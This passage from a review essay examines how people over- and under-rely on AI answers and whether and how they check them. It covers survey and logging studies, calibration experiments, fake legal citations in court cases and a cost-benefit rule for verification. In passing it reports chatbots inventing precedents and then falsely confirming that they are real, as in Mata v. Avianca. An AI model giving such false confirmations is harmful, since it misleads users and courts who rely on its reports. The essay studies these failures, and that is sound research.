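| 3: AI on request, reminders of stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
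| 4: AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The table shows the share of questions on which people suspended judgment. When AI was available, putting money at stake raised that share by about six percentage points in Studies 3 and 4 but made no detectable difference in Study 2. In Studies 2 and 3, where people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, having money at stake also led them to request it less often. In all three studies, people with AI got more questions right when money was at stake, though never as many as people without AI.

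Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would do less to restore suspension of judgment when AI was available. None of the three studies supported this. The percentage-point increase in suspension from adding stakes did not differ significantly between people with and without AI. This is mildly good news, since it suggests that people with a chatbot still respond when errors have consequences for them.

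The response was far smaller than was in the participants' interest. In Study 3, when money was at stake, people with AI got about 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong. That comes to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

### Whether the deference was reasonable

A person can follow a wrong answer without reasoning badly. Anna follows every wrong answer she receives and still does better than Ben, who follows nine out of ten. This is again the track-record argument for pre-emption, which applies whenever a person has reason to think a source is more reliable than she is but can't spot its errors. The harm from following wrong answers depends on how often the source is wrong, which the researchers set in these experiments.

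The results of Study 1 by Shaw and Nave show how much the error rate matters. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, and people go on using it as they did in the study, their accuracy is

0.710*p* + 0.315(1 − *p*).

People using the assistant would be more accurate than the 45.8% that people achieved without AI if the assistant were right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles correctly, while someone who copied every answer would get 90%. Most of the errors people made would be on puzzles where the assistant was right but they ignored it or rejected its answer.

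Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Wharton Executive Education leaves out this concession and concludes that the danger was "deference to AI".

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study may have been sensible to rely on the AI even though it was nearly always wrong. The researchers agree that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that their design rules this explanation out because the model was not a reliable tool. Whether it is sensible to delegate, however, depends on what a person has reason to expect, and the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which this model fails. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, all three failed on Monica's car but were frequently right on the other five. Someone used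 to those chatbots could reasonably expect a good answer, and would then have little reason to write "I don't know". As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether suspension of judgment falls as far when the AI is usually right.

Reasonable deference doesn't explain everything, though. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third study who received feedback could learn that some of the assistant's answers were wrong, yet they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. That average includes the early puzzles, before they had received much feedback. Many puzzles of this type also take only seconds to check, which makes trusting even a good source harder to defend. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20 instead of the $1.10 stated in the puzzle.

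Both experiments are therefore good evidence that people often fail to notice wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that people would be better off deferring less to the chatbots they normally use. To show that, researchers would need to know how often those chatbots get their users' questions wrong and how well the same people would do alone.

### Rejecting right answers

Underreliance is easier to overlook, because nobody may notice that someone rejected a correct answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system also judged each price, using photographs and technical details. The researchers selected the cars so that the system's judgments matched those of a panel of three experts 75% of the time.

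A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored about 75%. Depending on what else the researchers showed them, the four groups averaged between 62% and 67%. People rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of all cases. They were right to do so in 9.7% of all cases and wrong in 20.8%, so their rejections did more than twice as much harm as good. (They received a fixed payment whatever their score, and had less reason to be careful than someone about to buy a car.)

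Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions, but seeing them agree still led people to follow the AI more often. This improved their decisions a little, but only because accepting more answers from a source that is right 75% of the time usually raises accuracy.

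The table compares this study with Shaw and Nave's, using the figures for puzzles on which people consulted the assistant. The last column is the average of the other two, so a person who accepts or rejects at random scores 50%.

| Study and condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 93% | 20% | 56% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2, no time limit | 80% | 25% | 53% |
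| Shaw and Nave, Study 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 28% | 48% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, control | 88% | 20% | 54% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 42% | 67% |
| Mishra and colleagues, overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Mishra and colleagues, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 56% |

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and some people would have reached the AI's answer without it. Still, both groups were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the people solving puzzles accepted too many answers and the people judging cars rejected too many. Explanations and separate verdicts made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict, but no better at telling whether it was right. Only payment and feedback produced a large improvement.

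Underreliance also appears when people work in teams. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, teams did not follow correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. This rate rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Teams that were better at answering questions were not reliably better at using AI, so knowing the subject may not be enough to tell good AI advice from bad.

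These counts weigh the two errors equally, although one is often worse than the other. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the worse error for community health workers. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so the chatbot has at worst failed to help, whereas accepting a wrong answer may harm a patient. This argument is convincing where the usual care is good. Where a worker has nobody to ask, or her training is out of date, rejecting a right answer can also leave a patient with the wrong treatment.

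### The confidence gap

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) shows that this probability, which users normally don't see, is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore not entirely due to a lack of information in the model.

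The researchers showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three are old models. The researchers then compared people's ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. For the trivia questions, they obtained the probability by asking the model whether its answer was true.

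| Model | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model gives the right one a higher probability about three times in four, but people rate it higher only about three times in five.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

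calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. An accountant who gives every answer from the 90% chatbot a rating of 90% has an error of zero, although her ratings don't discriminate at all. In the experiment, people's ratings had a much larger error than the models' probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 points whether or not they rated their expertise highly.

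The size of these errors depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' probabilities were low. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so someone who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident.

The wording of the explanations accounts for some of the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write long or short explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right. They did trust answers less when the explanation included phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, people's ratings were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So even if Quattrociocchi and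 colleagues are right about a model's default expressions of doubt, developers can tie the wording to the model's probability, which does carry information.

Better discrimination did not lead to better answers, however. After rating each multiple-choice answer from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, people chose a final answer, and 82% of the time they kept the model's. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's probability did not raise their accuracy either. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but most did not know enough about the subject to choose better ones.

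## Whether people check AI answers, and whether checking works

Someone who doubts an answer but doesn't know the subject can still look it up. Researchers can study checking by asking people whether they do it, logging which pages they open, or measuring whether those who check end up with better answers. These methods often give different results, and few studies use all of them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares 18 studies of people using AI systems. All 18 examined whether people relied on what the AI told them, but only six examined whether people verified it. The paper also separates attempting to verify from succeeding, because someone can look up an answer and still miss the error.

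### What people say they do

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. People have little reason to admit this falsely, so the true share may be higher. But the figure doesn't show how often they skipped the check, or whether the output mattered.

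*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) compares what people said with what they did. At the Technion, an Israeli university, the researchers asked 30 adults to advise a friend about an expensive detox diet and then about a second topic, such as Ritalin for children. Each person researched both topics with Google and with Bing-Chat, an early chatbot that cited its sources, while the researchers watched over Zoom. In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 30 said an author's expertise mattered when they judged a web page. But during the Google searches, only four had paid attention to who wrote a page, and one had looked up an author.

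These interviews are better evidence of what people think they should do than of how often they do it. But self-reports don't always exaggerate checking, as the next study shows.

### What the logs show

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions online. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, with links to sources. For each person, the chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. For example, when the question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, the chatbot's right answer was bottlenose dolphins and its wrong one was Asian elephants. People could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages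 they opened.

Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on every one of the six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 checked some answers this way but not others.

People were not detectably more or less likely to open other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is not surprising, since the researchers had given right and wrong answers a similar structure. If people can't tell which answers are suspect, checking half of them will catch, on average, only half of the errors, even if every check is perfect.

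People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had looked up the answers and found three of them wrong may have reported less trust as a result. The link between trust and not checking could therefore exist partly because checking lowered people's trust.

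The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened. Judging by the average number of pages per question, that is about 20 visits out of 2,000. In one respect this is good, because a page that someone finds for herself is a more independent check than one the chatbot chose. But it also means that the chatbot's links led hardly anyone to read its sources. (The search button made it easy to look elsewhere, and the total seems to include pages of search results, which would lower the percentage.)

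Yazan and colleagues also asked people how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Based on the replies, they classed 33 people as always checking and 115 as checking under certain conditions, while 51 did not mention checking. In the logs, more than twice as many people always checked, and fewer than half as many checked occasionally. The comparison is loose because the question was about trust, not how often people checked. Still, it suggests that people think they check in response to particular answers when they mostly check out of habit.

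People probably check less in ordinary life than they did in the experiment. Participants knew the extension was recording them, and many others dropped out when they learned they had to install it.

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues report that the Pew Research Center analysed the everyday Google searches of 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. Pew's figures for March 2025 show that when a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session when the page had a summary.

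Not clicking a source doesn't always mean that someone failed to check the answer. Some people already know roughly what the answer should be, and others ask about things too trivial to verify. Pew also did not randomly assign summaries to searches, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of question that produce them. But few people can have learned from the cited sources whether the summary was accurate, because so few opened them.

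### How people check

Logs of web addresses don't show what a person was trying to find out. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own research. The participants thought aloud and did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

Six of them put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other work. This saves them from checking claims they never use. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who put off checking may never do it, and a false claim can influence what they read and ask in the meantime.

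Most people who checked an answer did so because it clashed with something they already knew. People new to a topic often did not check. One woman came across a method called "participatory impact", said she had never heard of it, and decided it was "I guess, useful". Newcomers like her most need to check, because they are the least able to spot an error unaided.

A successful check could also discourage further ones. One researcher had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so she looked up a quotation in the original paper. She found it and did not check the next two. Like Bodhi's Kālāmas, she trusted the source on the rest. But if a tenth of a chatbot's quotations were false, a single check would find nothing wrong nine times out of ten.

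The checks themselves had various weaknesses:

- One researcher asked the chatbot for sources three times. She got invented references, and the same two partly relevant links kept coming back.
- Several people searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had paraphrased or they misremembered the phrase.
- One relied on a search tool's label, which wrongly described a paper as a systematic review, and discarded the paper for that reason.
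- One noticed that two chatbots gave some of the same answers and took this as support, although chatbots often share errors.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues also count it as a failure when someone looked for a reference and found that it did not exist. I disagree, because such a check is meant to expose invented references. In the best check they describe, a researcher who did not trust ChatGPT's arithmetic recalculated the example in a programming environment.

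Many answers began by restating the question, which made them seem relevant even when the rest was not. One researcher asked a chatbot for papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. When the suggested papers turned out to be about something else, he reread his prompts for a mistake, and only then found that the chatbot had never supplied what he asked for.

People who are thinking aloud don't mention checks that never occur to them. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe most quick decisions not to verify.

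In the Technion study, half of the participants clicked on links Bing-Chat supplied, usually to see whether it had summarised those pages correctly. Such checks can reveal a misreported source but not a biased selection, since the chatbot chose the pages. On Google, all 30 participants opened at least three sources they had picked themselves. These habits may have changed since the researchers collected their data in summer 2023, when most participants had hardly used tools like Bing-Chat.

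In a study by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues, no participant asked Bing-Chat what expertise its sources had or why it had chosen them, even though the researchers had demonstrated such questions in a training session. The researchers recommend teaching people to ask these questions. The replies might point to evidence that a person can then look up, but they don't replace looking it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether precedents it had invented were real, and its replies wrongly confirmed that they were.

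### Whether checking makes people more accurate

In the logging experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The choice of questions explains some of this. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them to exploit conflicts between sources, and they made the chatbot's wrong answer the one that misleading search results gave most often, so people who searched could easily find pages confirming it. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, for France, but they concede that 2000, for Estonia, is defensible under a slightly different wording.

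Searching online to check whether news articles were true also made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true, according to five experiments by Kevin Aslett and others (2024) that Yazan and colleagues cite.

Consulting further AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, did predict higher accuracy overall, but mainly when the first chatbot was already right. In those cases, opening one standard deviation more AI pages was associated with about 70% higher odds of a correct answer. When the first chatbot was wrong, the odds were about 12% higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no increase.

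This matters because people check to catch wrong answers. When the chatbot is right, a second source that agrees can only stop someone from abandoning the right answer. That helps people who reject too many answers, but not people who accept every answer. Shared errors between AI systems would produce this pattern, because the second system would tend to repeat the first one's mistake.

The evidence is too weak to show that AI sources are useless for catching errors. The estimate for wrong answers is compatible with up to about 40% higher odds, and the gap between it and the estimate for right answers could be due to chance. There is also reason to doubt the overall benefit. People who used more AI sources than others were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more than usual. People who consult several AI tools may therefore be more accurate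 for some other reason. But people may also look harder when a question is difficult, which would make any kind of checking seem less useful than it is. I would not take the experiment as support for the paper's suggestion that people verify answers with other AI tools.

The chatbot's tone also affected how often people agreed with it. Half of the participants saw answers that began "Amazing question!" and included emojis. Their odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong were about twice those of the other participants. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. A warm tone may therefore make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants checked or on their accuracy.

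A larger experiment found more encouraging results for checking the evidence directly. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about YouTube videos on topics such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some people had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant worked normally for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third without warning. The researchers logged whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer.

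In that third round, among people who had not watched the relevant part, those with an assistant got only about 20% of the questions right, 29–32 percentage points below those without one. Among people who had watched it, the gap was only 5–9 points. Average confidence hardly differed between people with a normal assistant, a deceptive one or none.

People chose whether to watch the video, so some of the difference may come from watchers being more careful in general. Some also watched before asking the assistant, so they weren't using the video to check its answer. The gap is still large, as one would expect when the evidence is short, clear and independent of the assistant. While the assistant was accurate, people who didn't watch did only 5–8 points worse, so people had some reason to stop watching.

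Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instructed participants to check AI answers, rather than leaving them to decide whether to check. The 162 participants judged AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The table shows the average results. I calculated the shares of right and wrong answers from the reported averages, so they are approximate.

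| Material for checking | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 81% | 98% | 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but there was a large difference in the errors they caught. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they did well on the 70% that were right but missed more than half of those that were wrong. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did.

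Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against them anyway. The result therefore shows how easily people can mistake a persuasive justification for a check. A model that looked for errors might have done better.

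### Invented citations in court

In court, mistakes have real consequences and an opponent has a motive to find them. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers could not find the precedents and told the judge. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge appointed to manage disputes over evidence found the authorities cited in a brief persuasive enough to look up, and discovered that some did not exist.

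Opposing lawyers and judges sometimes miss invented material too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated, and the opposing lawyers had not noticed. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia signed an order that relied on non-existent cases, and the error was discovered only on appeal. A database search would have revealed a problem in both cases, so they are evidence that people did not check rather than that checking fails.

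According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts treat such filings as failures of professional verification rather than as excusable faults in a tool. Courts expect less checking from customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal still held the airline responsible.

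Several people keep public lists of these court matters. The best known is the database of Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. The tracker Demir used for his 2026 study of legal citations contained more than 2,000 matters, but many involve real authorities, so the total includes more than invented cases.

Such a total doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. A case usually enters a tracker only if someone noticed the problem, a court mentioned it in writing, and the people who run the tracker found out. A total of 2,000 could come from 2,500 faulty filings of which opponents and judges caught 80%, or from 100,000 of which they caught 2%. A rising total may mean that more people are using AI, that judges are checking more carefully, or that more of them are reporting what they find.

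The lists also include invented cases more often than real decisions cited for points they don't support, because invented cases are easier to expose. To estimate how often false citations reach the courts, someone would have to draw filings at random, including from cases that settled before anyone replied, and check every citation against the decision itself.

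## When a check is worth its cost, and what helps people check

Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how good the check is. A lawyer who checked every citation in every filing would catch more invented cases, but she would have less time for the rest of her clients' work.

### A rule for when to check

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an AI system to prepare tax returns, and an accountant has to decide whether to check one before sending it. She should check it if

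*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·r*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that the return is wrong, *d* is the chance that her check finds the error, and *L* is the loss she avoids by finding it. On the right, *c* is the cost of the check, *f* is the chance that she wrongly rejects a correct return, and *r* is the cost of that mistake.

In this example, the check takes $20 of her time and finds 80% of errors, each of which would cost the client $2,000. She also rejects 5% of correct returns by mistake and wastes $50 redoing each one. If 5% of returns are wrong, a check brings an average benefit of $80 and costs about $22, so it is worth making. If only 0.5% are wrong, the benefit falls to $8 while the cost hardly changes, so it is not. The benefit equals the cost when about 1.4% of returns are wrong. Even at 0.5%, she should check a return if an error in it would cost more than about $5,600.

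The accountant can often choose between several checks. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, a 2026 paper, treats this choice as a separate problem because checkers differ in cost and in how often they accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Suppose a program tests the return's arithmetic for $2, finds 30% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct returns. At an error rate of 5%, the accountant's own check is the better choice. At 0.5%, her check costs more than it saves, but the program still saves about 50 cents a return after its cost.

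The rule assumes she will act on the result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a third option, which is to decline, at a fixed cost, to use the information, and proves that a check is worthless if no result could change the decision. Suppose doing a return by hand costs $100, 5% of the AI's returns are wrong, and a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time. A return that fails the check then has a 32% chance of being wrong, and one that passes has a 0.6% chance. If an error costs only $200, the accountant should send the return even if it fails, because the expected loss is $64. If an error costs $50,000, she should do the return by hand even if it passes, because the expected loss is still about $290. The check can help only when an error costs between about $310 and $17,200. The simpler rule misses the upper limit because it compares checking only with sending the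 return unchecked.

Language models sometimes run unnecessary checks. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could test one of two collaborators, one of which might later be replaced. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models ran, 107 were on the collaborator that would stay the same. The models learned more about that collaborator, but not enough to justify the cost of the test.

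The timing of checks also matters. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested an AI agent that repairs software in many small steps. The agent solved 76.6% of the problems when it checked 4% of its steps, all near the end of the task, and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but checking every fifth step took about five times as many checks and did no better.

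### When errors become rarer but more numerous

As AI systems improve, the chance *p* that an output is wrong falls, and checking a single output stops being worth the effort. The total number of errors can still grow, because people use better and cheaper systems more. For example, a 5% error rate across 1,000 outputs produces 50 errors, while a 0.5% rate across 20,000 produces 100.

The number of uncaught errors can grow much faster. With the old system, the firm checks all 1,000 returns and finds 40 of the 50 errors, so ten reach clients. With the new one, it checks none of the 20,000 returns, and all 100 errors reach clients. Skipping the checks is reasonable, because checking every return would cost about $450,000 and avoid only $160,000 in losses. Each client's risk of receiving a wrong return has also fallen, from 1% to 0.5%.

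A larger total number of errors may be acceptable in tax returns if twenty times as much work gets done, because each return mostly affects one client. The extra errors are more worrying when other people build on the outputs. A false citation that a judge adopts can mislead lawyers in later cases, and an unsound lemma can invalidate other proofs that rely on it.

Checking can also limit how much useful work gets done. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, shows that when checking results takes much more work than producing them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people or machines can check. A model that writes twice as many proofs adds little to mathematics if the people who check them are already busy full-time.

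### Checking a sample

The firm can also check a random sample. If a share *p* of all returns is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen returns are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the firm finds no errors in *n* returns, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for a sample of 300 and 0.5% for 600.

This assumes that the check never misses an error. If it finds only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8*n), or about 0.6% for a sample of 600.

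A sample of 600 returns would contain only about three of the 100 errors, so checking it removes very few. Sampling is mainly useful for showing whether the error rate has risen above 1.4%, the level above which checking every return would be worth the cost again. Checking the sample costs about $13,500, compared with $450,000 for all the returns.

A random sample gives much less protection when errors cluster in rare cases. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 returns are for clients who moved abroad during the year, and the system gets half of those wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is still 0.5%. A random sample of 300 contains three of the unusual returns on average and has a 22% chance of containing no errors. The firm could then conclude, correctly, that fewer than 1% of its returns are wrong, even though each client who moved abroad faced a 50% risk of a wrong return.

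If someone suspects that these returns are harder, the firm can sample them separately or check all 200. Checking all 200 would cost about $4,250 and avoid the same $160,000 in losses as checking everything. But someone has to think of the category first. If only 20 returns are of some unusual kind that nobody has singled out, a random sample of 600 will miss all of them 54% of the time.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, doubts that sampling works for legal documents written by AI. He argues that each document is a particular piece of writing, not a draw from a fixed collection, so a judgment about one does not carry over to others. This is a good objection to testing a chatbot on old briefs and then trusting it with an unusual appeal. It is less convincing for an office that produces thousands of similar letters, because those letters form a collection it can sample.

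The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) similarly lets lawyers check an AI tool's output less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", as Williams explains. But he finds that lawyers have little evidence on which to judge this, because nobody has collected comparable evidence on how often AI tools fail at legal work (the rule's *p*), how bad the failures are (*L*) and how detectable they are (*d*).

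### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To factor 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, a person must do 22 divisions before reaching 83. Anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but if the primes are secret, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them from their product.

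Finding the right sentence to quote from a long judgment may take an hour, but a program can check almost instantly whether the quoted words appear there. Proof assistants can likewise quickly check formal proofs that took a long time to find. These checks settle only narrow questions. Finding the quoted words does not show that the court was stating its own view, since it may have been summarizing a losing argument.

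*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes quick partial checks, full recomputation and a superficial look at plausibility. In one of its examples, a proposed open reading frame (a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein) can pass several quick tests but fail a longer scan. Passing the quick tests is some evidence in its favour, but someone who treats them as complete will accept wrong answers built to pass them.

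A summary of scientific literature is much harder to check. A reader can compare each sentence with the paper it cites, but that won't show her whether the summary left out an important study. To find out, she has to search the literature again, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid. Williams makes the same point about legal drafts. A lawyer can look up a false citation or a misquoted source, but nothing in the draft shows that it omits a controlling decision. A New York judge has called the failure to follow controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

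Legal judgment is also hard to check. Even a lawyer who has all the relevant decisions must compare them with her client's case herself to check whether an AI system chose the closest one. A second opinion is useful here, but it takes about as much work as the first.

### Whether checking cancels the gain in legal work

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers because greater efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify outputs by hand. Lawyers need to check because AI systems are disconnected from reality and lack transparency, while lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and reasons that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients.

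Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to research and write a memo without AI. An AI system drafts it in ten minutes, and she spends two and a half hours reading the cited decisions and correcting the draft. She saves 80 minutes. If she also has to spend two hours searching for decisions the draft left out, she loses 40 minutes.

Yuvaraj could be right about a particular task, but I see no reason why the time spent checking should rise to match the time AI saves. A court decision, for example, takes no longer to read when a faster program found it. Higher stakes justify more checking, but they also justify more care with work done by hand.

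Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking was part of the job before AI. It adds that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify. A commenter with over 30 years in practice answers that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, because the lawyer keeps looking for something that does not exist. Lawyers who search textbooks and case indexes don't have this problem.

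Better tools can reduce the effort of checking. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj thinks automated systems don't solve the problem because they may have the same flaws. This is a fair criticism of using a second chatbot, but a program that looks up a citation in a database doesn't have to judge whether the citation sounds real.

Early trials of AI in legal work offer only weak evidence against Yuvaraj. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that law students finished realistic writing tasks 22% faster with GPT-4. But in a 2023 experiment on professional writing, most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or lightly edited, after spending an average of three minutes on edits. Such trials measure the time people save when they choose how much to check, and they may check far less than a court expects.

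A later trial gave law students either a tool that draws on legal sources or OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Both improved the quality of their work, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). But one of the researchers says in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI work had often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, though he thinks this is changing.

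*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 default judgments granted there and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

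Researchers built an assistant that evaluates each legal requirement and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original file. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching many pages, where errors fell by up to 62%.

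This is good evidence that people can check AI output and still save time when most questions are about what a document contains and they can open the evidence with one click. It is weaker evidence about open-ended research, where nobody can highlight a missing precedent. The students were not court staff, and the researchers based their answer key on a majority vote of law students who sometimes disagreed.

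Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. The students worked 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality, when an AI system highlighted passages, but they were neither faster nor better when it wrote summaries. The checking rule may explain this, because a reader can see at once what a highlighted passage says but has to go back to the complaint to check a summary.

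### Sources and visible contradictions

Even when checking is worthwhile, people may not do it, so researchers have tried changing what people see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

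| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds. Sources led them to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Even so, people with sources were barely better than chance at telling the two apart. (The first two rows are below 50% because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer tends to seem more plausible.)

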